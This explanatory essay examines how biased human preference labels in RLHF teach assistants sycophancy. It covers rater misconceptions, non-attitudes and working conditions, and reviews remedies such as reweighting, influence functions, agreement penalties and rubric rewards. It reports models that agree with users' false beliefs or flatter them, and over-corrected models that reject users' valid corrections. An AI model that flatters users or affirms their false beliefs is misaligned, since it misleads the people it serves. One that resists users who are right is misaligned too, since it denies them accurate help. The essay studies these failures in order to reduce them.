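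A developer can avoid this amplification by keeping the vote shares instead of the majority verdict. But adding raters then only makes the estimate of the 60% more precise, and the score gap that fits it is still about 0.41 in A's favour. Testing the reward model on held-back choices doesn't expose a bias shared by the raters who made them, because a reward model that has learned the bias predicts those choices better.

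### Factual errors count for little in an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) raised a related concern about single scores in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They had one group of crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them written by AI models, for ten kinds of error. Another group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors, and errors in repeating information from the request, lowered it much less.

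The crowdworkers agreed fairly well about which texts contained factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 of the answers themselves. The crowdworkers had missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Assertive answers also tended to get higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68.

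Hosking and colleagues concede that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, so there was usually no mistaken user to agree with. Still, the results show how raters can agree about accuracy and all be wrong. They also suggest that an overall impression affects judgments of fact. When the researchers showed an answer under a prompt it wasn't written for, raters marked it as less factual, although its facts had not changed. A rater who dislikes B's bluntness might likewise judge B less accurate.

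*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found in experiments that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and better written.

### Some labels may record no preference at all

So far, each rater has had some reason for preferring A. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't reflect any preference, and that developers should check whether a preference exists before deciding how to combine votes. They draw on work by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

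Ghafouri and colleagues place labels on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. The wet-hair examples here are illustrations.

| Kind of response | A rater who gives it | Information about her preference |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Doesn't care which answer wins and clicks one to finish the task | None |
| Constructed preference | Values both kindness and accuracy, and chooses by whichever comes to mind | Weak |
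| Measurement artefact | Misreads the task or doesn't notice that the answers disagree | None |
| Genuine preference | Would make the same choice on another day | Strong |

To test whether a rater has a genuine preference, researchers can show her the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two answers, or compare her choices on different items that involve the same value. A rater with a genuine preference should give much the same response each time.

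To try out the first check, the team searched PRISM for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

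The team had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they don't show that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. Deciding that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting also takes some judgment. These are also ratings of single answers, and a person who uses a 100-point scale erratically may still choose consistently between two answers that openly contradict each other.

The rewording check used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. On three pairs of requests with the same meaning, 71% of the ratings differed by no more than 15 points, but 17% differed by more than 30. So most of these judgments were fairly stable, but a substantial minority depended heavily on wording.

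In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters keep track of their own choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps. One praised a substituted answer as "specific and accurate", although it confused Lucifer with a planet and contained other errors.

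This doesn't mean the original choices were random. The page showed only one answer, so participants had to remember the wording to catch the swap, and some explanations still described the answer the person had originally chosen. The result is better evidence about explanations than about choices. If a rater can give a fluent reason for a choice she never made, a developer can't confirm a label is valid just by asking her to justify it. The participants also agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected by chance.

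### Inconsistency is a different problem from bias

Random inconsistency weakens the preference that the labels show. Suppose attentive raters choose A 20% of the time, but half of all raters click at random. A's share becomes

$$0.5\times20\%+0.5\times50\%=35\%$$

B still wins, but its score advantage falls from 1.39 to 0.62, and collecting more votes will make the majority settle on B. If a shared bias instead gives A 60% of the votes, the majority will settle on A, the wrong answer, as more votes come in.

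Wu measured the effect of random errors by reversing some of the HH-RLHF labels before training reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between winning and losing answers halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. When half the labels were reversed, the data held no information about which answer was better, and best-of-$N$ selection did no better than a random pick. But the reward model's scores still rose steadily as $N$ grew, so they could not be used to detect the failure.

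Consistency checks can detect random clicking but not a stable bias. A rater who believes the wet-hair story chooses A regardless of the day, the wording or the order, so she passes every check and her labels count as genuine preferences. Filtering out inconsistent raters can then increase the bias. If half the raters are believers who choose A 90% of the time and the rest click at random, A gets 70% of the votes. Removing the random clickers raises its share to 90%.

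Labels distorted by social comfort can pass the same checks. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of raters who understand "helpful" differently, some as informative and others as emotionally supportive, though each may apply their own meaning consistently. They acknowledge that consistency is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, and that detecting these differences requires other methods, such as interviewing raters about how they understood the question.

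In real data, inconsistent raters may also lean in one direction. In PluriHarms, raters whose ratings varied less within a theme, such as self-harm, rated requests as more harmful by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Counting every rater's vote equally therefore made the combined verdicts more lenient.

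It is less clear that the remaining raters were more accurate. The inconsistency score compares how much a rater's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary across randomly chosen requests. It doesn't measure whether she changes her mind about the same request. Requests about self-harm range from prevention advice to dangerous instructions, so a careful rater who distinguishes between them could look inconsistent. In a simulation with panels of five, drawing raters only from the more consistent half changed the verdicts on 17 requests, but drawing them only from the less consistent half also changed 11. Some of the changes may therefore come from using different people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

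### What surveys teach about agreement

Survey respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which researchers call acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that this bias shifts answers by about 10%. One suspected cause is reluctance to disagree with whoever wrote the question.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, resembles sycophancy but doesn't directly explain why a rater picks one answer over another, because a pairwise comparison gives the rater no statement to agree with. It matters more when researchers ask raters what they believe. Suppose 60% of people agree that wet hair causes colds, and 50% of a similar group agree that it does *not*. Without acquiescence, the two figures should add up to 100%. If acquiescence inflates both equally, the best estimate is that 55% hold the false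 belief. A researcher who asked only the first question would count too many believers and misjudge how strongly raters favor answers that match their own beliefs.

AI raters don't necessarily share this tendency. Braun gave five language models thousands of questions about legal texts. In English, rephrasing a neutral choice as a yes-or-no question generally made the models answer "no" more often, and most did so even when "no" meant agreeing with the statement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

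Even a confident answer may not reflect a settled belief. *Measuring Misperceptions?* (Graham, 2023) found that people who reported being 100% certain of falsehoods about topics such as climate change and vaccines often answered differently later. Some raters who seem committed to the wet-hair story may therefore be closer to guessing. Asking raters about their beliefs twice, some time apart, would help separate them from the committed believers.

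Surveys also suffer from social desirability bias. *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) describes this as respondents withholding the truth for fear that others will judge or punish them. *The Influence of Social Desirability on Sexual Behavior Surveys* (King, 2022) reports that misreporting is widespread in fields where researchers can check people's accounts against records. People tend to overreport behaviour their culture approves of and underreport the rest.

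Social comfort concerns how an answer feels or whether it embarrasses the user. It differs slightly from social desirability, which concerns how the rater will look to whoever reads her labels. Social desirability could push her towards A if she wants to seem kind, or towards B if she thinks the researchers are testing her knowledge. An experiment on sycophancy could therefore underestimate the effect of social comfort if participants guess its purpose and choose the correction to look well informed.

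### Raters who change with their working conditions

A rater's choices may also depend on her state of mind at the time. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work under prolonged stress, or read a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that validate the user immediately and delay any advice. This would strengthen a bias like social comfort without changing what the rater knows.

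The idea that psychological strain leads raters to prefer validating responses is a hypothesis without direct evidence. Most reports of such strain come from content moderation and safety labelling, and nobody has shown that it affects preference labels. One of five predictions is that raters will prefer unconditional validation more strongly the longer they have been exposed to distressing content, which only a company with raters' work records could test. Outsiders could test another prediction, that affected models will be especially validating when users write about distress or loneliness and close to normal on neutral questions. The hypothesis would look weaker if raters' choices stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

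Their calculations show why a passing state might not average out. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. Its overall share rises by

$$0.20\times15=3\text{ percentage points}$$

A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which gives the validating answer a score advantage of about 0.12. The shift remains even if every rater works independently, because strain always biases their choices in the same direction.

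Shared working conditions create a further problem, since raters whose choices are correlated provide less information than their number suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of raters is

$$\frac{1000}{1+(200-1)\times0.1}\approx48$$

The correlation is illustrative, because no one has measured it for preference labels. If it were that high, a developer who treated the 1,000 votes as independent would greatly overstate how certain the result was. Repeating items also might not reveal the effect of strain unless raters saw them again under different conditions.

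### The case for trusting what people choose

People's preferences still matter. Feeling understood is a real benefit to someone with a sore throat, and a correct answer does her little good if its tone makes her stop reading. She is also the best judge of whether she liked an answer. An expert who overrules her choice, claiming to serve her considered interest, may be replacing her preferences with the expert's own.

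Some people ask for warmth when they describe what they want from AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short descriptions written by PRISM participants in 75 countries, and found that 23% mentioned friendliness or care and 22% mentioned politeness. Some participants wanted emotional support or validation of their feelings. One wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way", which suggests that some people value kind words even when they know the sympathy isn't real.

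Much of the agreement that raters reward is also warranted. Users are often right, and an assistant that argues with them when they are is annoying and wrong. In the Meta audit, answers that wrongly pushed back usually lost, so a developer who discarded every vote for agreement would lose useful evidence against such answers. Unstable preferences can be informative too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if a rater chooses one answer in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on that as a weak preference.

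These are good reasons to treat labels as evidence of what people like, and sometimes of what helps them, but they don't show that the answer people like is true. People also don't say they want pleasantness at the expense of truth. Truthfulness was the most common request in the PRISM descriptions, at 49%, more than twice as common as friendliness. Some participants wanted the truth even if "it hurts", and many asked the AI to admit when it was unsure.

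We can't tell from the 49% figure how people would weigh truth against comfort. Participants wrote whatever came to mind first, in descriptions that averaged 40 words, and nobody asked them to choose between the two. They also meant different things by truth, including expert consensus, cited sources and unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. A rater who believes the wet-hair story could sincerely ask for truthfulness and then choose A.

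Satisfaction can also change when people learn more. Claude users who had acted against their own values on the AI's advice gave below-average ratings, which suggests this happens. An early thumbs-up can accurately record how a user felt and still be poor evidence of what she would, on reflection, consider good for her.

A preference dataset can be a valid measure of tone but not of truth. A reward model usually gives each answer a single score, so when a rater chooses a warm, false answer over a cold, true one because of its warmth, that vote also raises the score of the false claim.

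### Which uses of the labels survive?

Preference labels work best when the answers don't differ in accuracy. If two answers both explain that viruses cause colds, raters can judge which is clearer or kinder. They can also choose between two poems, where their enjoyment is much of what the developer wants to know. People who rate answers to their own messages can judge whether an answer addressed what they meant, and their votes can help predict which version of an assistant people will choose to use. For all these uses, the developer still has to collect labels from people who resemble the intended users and check that they aren't clicking at random.

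The labels can also be evidence about facts that raters know well. In the misconception experiment by Sharma and colleagues, people usually preferred the correction, most reliably for the easiest myths. But the developer needs separate evidence that the raters know the subject, because their votes look the same whether they share knowledge or a misconception.

Without that evidence, preference labels can't establish whether a commonly misunderstood claim is true, when a user needs correcting, or whether one assistant is more honest than another. They are also weak evidence of long-term benefit if people rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences. These limits remain even when raters agree closely or a reward model predicts their choices well.

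Existing preference datasets generally record which answer won, but not whether the two answers differed in tone, facts or both. A developer who wants to use the labels only for what they validly measure must therefore first work out how the answers in each pair differ.

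## What reduces the bias, and what does each remedy cost?

A developer can reduce the two biases while collecting labels, preparing the dataset or training the assistant. Acting early addresses the cause but requires new labels. Existing labels can be used if the developer acts late, but someone then has to specify which users are wrong for the training program. Most tests so far cover a single step, such as whether a method can find bad labels, and don't measure the effect on a finished assistant.

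### Changing how people give labels

The table lists five changes to the way developers collect labels.

| Change | Effect on self-agreement | Effect on social comfort | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger judges, not the author | Reduces it if the stranger doesn't share the belief | Removes the author's own embarrassment | The stranger may misread the request |
| Experts judge | Reduces it within their subject | Probably little | Money and time |
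| Raters can consult sources | Reduces it if they look and are persuaded | Probably little | More minutes per comparison |
| Separate questions on truth and tone | None, if the mistake is sincere | Gives kindness its own score | More questions, and a choice of weights |
| Raters state their own belief first | Makes it measurable | Makes it measurable | The question may influence the choice |

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that independent labelling makes assistants less sycophantic, but nobody has tested this. Independent labelling would help least with common myths, because the independent raters may believe them too.

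Experts label differently from crowdworkers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair. The groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but produced identical rankings of the six models that had written the answers. A reward model learns from the individual pairs, so a developer who checked only the rankings would miss what experts change in the training data. The comparison doesn't show that the experts were right more often or that they favoured agreement less. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) regarded experts as the gold standard but said that cost and time kept them from using experts regularly. A developer could save money by sending experts only the mixed pairs.

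Raters without sources miss many errors. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one of two long answers and avoided changing the style. Excluding ties, three raters picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That experiment didn't measure how sources change votes on mixed pairs, but the made-up rates from the wet-hair example can illustrate a possible effect. With half the raters believing the myth, answer A won 60% of the votes. If two-thirds of the believers gave up the myth after reading a medical reference, only a sixth of all raters would still believe it, and A's share would fall to 40%. The reference wouldn't change the vote of a rater who already knows about viruses but chooses A because B seems unkind.

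Separate questions would let that rater say so without marking A as the better answer overall. HelpSteer2, a public dataset, has separate human scores for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, though none of these measures warmth. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores using weights from HelpSteer2's developers, which count correctness more than twice as much as coherence and count verbosity against an answer. Such weights make the trade-off between truth and other qualities explicit, but they don't make the correctness scores accurate. Hosking and colleagues found that raters missed more errors in assertive answers, which suggests that style would still affect those scores. According to Lambert, it is an open question whether ratings on several scales capture preferences better than plain comparisons.

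Developers can also give raters a more tactful correction to choose. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took replies that told Reddit users they were in the wrong and had language models rewrite them to acknowledge the user's perspective without changing the conclusion. Two hundred people each compared five pairs. Rewriting raised the rated quality of human commenters' replies by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, but that of AI models' replies by only 0.13 points, perhaps because those were already fairly tactful.

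This is strong evidence that people prefer corrections to be tactful. It doesn't show that they would prefer a tactful correction to an answer that agrees, because participants never saw an answer of that kind. The small effect for AI replies suggests that developers whose models are already polite would gain little from making them more tactful.

The same experiment shows why it helps to record beliefs. Before participants saw the replies, they rated whether the user was in the wrong. Those who thought so also preferred the tactful version, so sympathy with the user can't explain the result. Existing datasets rarely allow this check. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that PRISM links raters' profiles to their feedback, but a general profile doesn't show whether someone believes the wet-hair story. PRISM also has only one person rate each conversation, as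 *Whose Gold?* notes, so nobody can compare how a believer and a non-believer judged the same answers.

### Do people reward sycophancy less once they notice it?

A cheaper remedy is to make raters aware of the problem. People can recognise sycophancy when a researcher asks about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire with 877 participants, who read other people's conversations with chatbots. The questionnaire's eight statements cover uncritical agreement ("Supported A's viewpoint"), obsequiousness ("Showed excessive flattery") and excitement.

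In their second study, the researchers told some chatbots to agree with and flatter the user, and others to challenge the user. Readers gave the flattering chatbots an average sycophancy score of 4.09 out of 5 and the challenging ones 2.70. The difference is 2.32 standard deviations, so if the scores followed bell curves, a random flattering conversation would score higher than a random challenging one about 95% of the time. In the next study, the gap was smaller but still large, at 3.94 against 2.92. Both kinds of chatbot were rather extreme, and readers would presumably find it harder to spot the milder agreement in ordinary answers.

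Readers' ratings of the quality of the chatbot's information barely correlated with how much uncritical agreement they noticed (−0.08 in one study and zero in the next). Ratings were lower when readers noticed obsequiousness (−0.27 and −0.33) and higher when they noticed excitement (0.26 in both). People therefore seem to mark down grovelling but not plain agreement, which does the most damage when the user is wrong.

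A developer could get information that the overall preference doesn't contain by asking raters the three questions about agreement alongside the usual comparison. But the answers don't distinguish sycophancy from warranted agreement. A chatbot that rightly supports a user's view would also score high on "Supported A's viewpoint", so the developer would still need to know whether the user was right.

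Warnings have a weak effect on ratings. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such validation had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

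The plain AI label had no detectable effect. Both stronger labels slightly lowered trust and perceived objectivity, but only the strongest significantly lowered the answers' quality ratings, by 0.14 standard deviations. In the earlier live chats by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation raised quality ratings by roughly 0.33 standard deviations, so the strongest label might cancel less than half of that advantage. No label reliably changed how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

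The participants each rated one conversation of their own, with no alternative for comparison. A paid rater comparing two answers might make better use of a warning. But the participants still held the belief that the chatbot had encouraged, and a warning that leaves a false belief in place does not reduce self-agreement.

### Correcting an existing dataset

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid and rebalancing them before training. They did not train a model on rebalanced data, but we can calculate what rebalancing could achieve.

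In the earlier example of accurate raters and users who are right 80% of the time, a reward model that couldn't distinguish right users from mistaken ones scored agreement 1.39 higher than disagreement, whether or not the user was right. If the developer counts each comparison with a mistaken user four times, the two groups carry equal weight, agreement wins half of the weighted comparisons, and the model no longer favors it. This weighting reduces statistical precision, so 1,000 comparisons are worth about as much as 640 equally weighted ones.

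Balancing removes this shortcut but not the raters' own bias. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when the user is wrong, they still prefer it in 80% of the balanced data, and the tilt is 1.39 again. A better reward model that can identify mistaken users would still learn the 60% preference from the extra-weighted pairs. Developers would therefore also need to correct the labels on those pairs.

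Min and colleagues tried to find such labels with influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how much one training example affects a model. A researcher first collects a small trusted set of comparisons, in this case ones in which the winning answer was helpful, objective and not sycophantic. The method then estimates whether giving one ordinary label slightly more weight would make the reward model better or worse at predicting the trusted set:

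$$I_i=-\,(\nabla L_{\text{trusted}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_i$$

Here $\nabla \ell_i$ describes how the model's error on label $i$ changes as its parameters change, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ describes the same for the trusted set. The matrix $H$ accounts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each parameter. $I_i$ is negative if learning label $i$ reduces the error on the trusted set and positive if it increases that error, which makes the label suspect. Computing $I_i$ doesn't require retraining the model for each label, which would be far too slow.

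To test this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from the helpful half of HH-RLHF and reversed 4.17% of the labels (about 625) so that the more sycophantic answer won. Their trusted set had 171 comparisons. The method reached an AUC of 0.711, meaning it rated a randomly chosen reversed label as more suspect than a randomly chosen untouched one 71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods reached about 60%. At the same false-alarm rate, the method found 14.8 percentage points more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did. But the researchers had asked GPT-4o which answer was more helpful, so asking it which was more sycophantic might have narrowed the gap.

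An AUC of 0.711 is too low for automatic cleaning when biased labels are rare. If the scores of reversed labels and of the others followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the reversed labels would also flag about 22% of the others. The developer would then need people to check about 310 reversed labels mixed with 3,100 others.

The best-known result on real labels concerns a different bias, raters' preference for longer answers. Researchers used a trusted set of concise answers to find raters with this preference. When people reviewed the 100 most suspect labels in the original data, they judged 47 to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. The main drawback is the need for a trusted set. About 50 examples can be enough, but they have to resemble the training data (the AUC fell to 0.620 when the examples came from HelpSteer2), and the people who choose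 them must not share the raters' misconceptions. Given such a set, the method could find labels distorted by raters' beliefs or by social comfort.

Cleaning also assumes that the problem lies in particular labels. Blank and colleagues used a related method to remove up to 60,000 of the most suspect pairs from OLMo 3's preference data, but the trained model was just as sycophantic as before. The same method had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63% after filtering only 30,000 pairs. The sycophancy signal was weak but present in all the pairs whose winning answers came from the larger, more sycophantic model, and a random 75,000 of them were enough to reproduce the full effect.

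Changing the source of the answers or the training method helped. Blank and colleagues recommend taking winning and losing answers from models that are about equally sycophantic. Training the model to imitate only the winning answers raised sycophancy less than half as much, but the model then can't learn from the losing answers. These pairs came from AI systems, and filtering might work better on a dataset with a few thousand mistaken human votes.

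### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Developers can also correct the scores that the assistant trains on, without changing the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from making an assistant agree more with a false belief.

The derivation starts from the earlier training formula, in which each answer has the weight $e^{\beta r}$. Let $m_A$ be the average of these weights over the agreeing answers, and $m_C$ the average over the corrections. Then

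$$\text{new odds of agreement}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{m_A}{m_C}$$

If the developer subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of every agreeing answer, each of their weights shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, and so does their average. The odds stay where they were when this factor exactly cancels the ratio:

$$e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_A}{m_C}=1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_A}{m_C}$$

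If $m_A$ is smaller than $m_C$, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the simplest wet-hair example, every agreeing answer scores 0.405 higher than every correction, so the ratio is $e^{0.405\beta}$ and the penalty is 0.405 at every pressure $\beta$. An assistant that starts out agreeing 40% of the time would agree 69% of the time at pressure 3 without the penalty, and would stay at 40% with it.

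When scores vary, the penalty depends on the pressure, so a developer who increases the pressure would have to recalculate the penalty. In the earlier example where a fifth of the agreeing answers were terrible and the rest beat corrections 65% of the time, the penalty is about 0.40 at pressure 1 and 0.54 at pressure 3.

The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so the agreeing answers keep their order, as do the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that no other assistant that meets the limit stays closer to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty works against both biases because it doesn't depend on why raters preferred agreement. But it only prevents an increase and leaves the original 40% in place.

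This result is theoretical, and Shapira and colleagues did not train an assistant with the penalty. Applying the penalty would require one detector for agreement and another for false beliefs. Suppose users are right in 80 of 100 messages and the false-belief detector is correct 90% of the time. It would flag 18 of the 20 mistaken users but also 8 of the 80 who are right, so almost a third of the penalties would push the assistant to dispute a true statement. Training may also lead the assistant to agree in ways that the agreement detector misses, such as recommending a good hairdryer without comment. Shapira and colleagues expect problems of this kind. They also propose a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which is easier to compute but will be too large for some prompts and too small for others.

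*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) supports the general idea with an earlier experiment. Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise sycophancy. They subtracted the probe's output from the reward and used the result to pick the best of several answers. The chosen answers were less sycophantic with both families of open models they tried. However, picking among finished answers is a less demanding test of a detector than training a model against it for thousands of steps.

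### Rewards with visible weights

A standard reward model gives a single score, so a developer can't see how much of that score comes from agreement. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward whose parts can be inspected. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 behaviours and used 89 in their experiments. A language model scores an answer on each behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of these scores.

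To score sycophancy under the rubric, a grader compares the answer with fresh answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed. An assistant that praises a poem only after the user says she likes it gets a high sycophancy score, but the score is low if it praises the poem either way.

To set the starting weights, Gaebler and colleagues had three open models rank answers according to the constitution, which discourages sycophancy. The weights that best explained Gemma's rankings rewarded sycophancy, while the weight on sycophancy was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Written principles and an AI judge were therefore not enough to keep the bias out, and it would not have been visible in an ordinary reward model.

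The researchers then made the weight increasingly negative, selected the highest-scoring answers and fine-tuned each model on them. To test the models, they had each one rate the same text from one to five, once after a user said he liked it and once after a user said he disliked it. The negative weight substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked for written arguments, although training had used only poems and solutions to maths problems. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the grader made mistakes.

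The method needs much more computing than a single score, since a model has to grade each answer on dozens of behaviours and write extra answers for the comparisons. The researchers also selected from fixed sets of answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would learn to exploit the rubric under stronger pressure. AI models produced the rankings. In a separate test with artificially biased labels, the rubric passed on much less gender bias than ordinary reward models, but nobody ran that test with raters who favour agreement.

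### Would AI judges do better than people?

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports using feedback that doesn't come from human raters. AI judges don't tire, and they are good at detecting agreement. When three language models rated 838 conversations on the Social Sycophancy Scale, their ratings separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones more sharply than people's ratings had. Conlon and Schwardmann used a language model to identify which points a chatbot had raised in a conversation. It matched human raters 79% of the time, while the human raters matched each other 73% of the time.

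AI-made preference data can also reflect whether a user's belief is true. In OLMo 3's data, when only one of the two answers endorsed the user's premise, that answer won 87.3% of the time if the premise was true and 10.6% of the time if it was false.

An AI judge that recognises agreement may still value it wrongly, though. The AI judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues chose validating answers far more often than people did, and Meta's experiment showed that training with a rubric for "supportiveness" can make a model agree inappropriately. The positive weight for Gemma is consistent with these results. When one model labels a whole dataset, the labels also share its errors. Asking the model again does not remove these shared errors, just as a majority vote does not remove a misconception that most raters hold. Practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* said that AI raters tended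 to make fewer errors than people but that the errors were harder to explain.

Developers have had mixed success in fully automating the curation of preference data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project in which people and AI models curated data together, reports that automatic curation alone did not give satisfactory results. Dividing the questions is more promising. AI systems can detect whether an answer agrees with the user, verified references can be used to check whether the user is right, and people can judge which of two accurate answers is clearer or kinder.

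### When a remedy goes too far

An assistant that has learned to resist users may also resist users who are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a test in which a user offered valid corrections to models' wrong answers on 1,000 questions. Models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27% to 47% of these corrections, while models trained to reason about the user's suggestion accepted 65% to 80%.

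Other researchers have found the same tension. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt a position that a user endorses with how often they adopt one from a source described as reliable. Across open-weight models and simple remedies, the two rates correlated at 0.90, so the models that adopted users' positions least often also tended to disregard reliable sources. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that sycophancy and updating on evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network, which helps explain why remedies for sycophancy often impair updating too.

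The trade-off may depend partly on how researchers run the test. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), giving in to wrong objections and accepting right ones are linked when a model can't finish its reasoning, but not when it can write a full reply. Blank and colleagues allowed only a short answer without explanation, so a model that gave in on their test might have defended its answer with more room to reason.

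Whether a remedy helps also depends on how often users are right. The table shows three hypothetical assistants, each facing 100 objections to its answers. The last two columns count the wrong objections each assistant gives in to and the correct ones it rejects.

| Assistant | Gives in to wrong objections | Accepts right objections | Mistakes if 80 objections are right | Mistakes if 20 are right |
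|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any remedy | 40% | 90% | 16 | 34 |
| After a crude remedy | 10% | 40% | 50 | 20 |
| After a selective remedy | 15% | 85% | 15 | 15 |

The crude remedy cuts sycophancy by three-quarters, so a benchmark that measured only sycophancy would rank it first. But when users are usually right, it triples the number of mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* therefore recommends reporting both rates. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) adds that a single count of how often a model changes its answer can hide such differences. In its tests, larger models were less sycophantic but not necessarily better at accepting corrections.

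A remedy can also make an assistant cold, and some measures of sycophancy would encourage this. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite human replies to be more tactful, and the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. Yet the rewritten replies scored much higher for sycophancy on a combination of measures taken mostly from ELEPHANT. Training against those measures would teach an assistant to drop phrases such as "I can understand why you like the poem", even when it goes on to say that the poem has serious flaws.

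To catch this, a developer has to measure the verdict and the manner separately. Gaebler and colleagues' rubric does something similar by scoring feedback that is too harsh or too soft as separate faults, so reducing one doesn't automatically count as success on the other. Isley and colleagues found that simply asking models to be more receptive could also make them defer more to the user. When they first anchored a model to its own independent judgment and then asked for a receptive reply, the replies became much more tactful without becoming more deferential.
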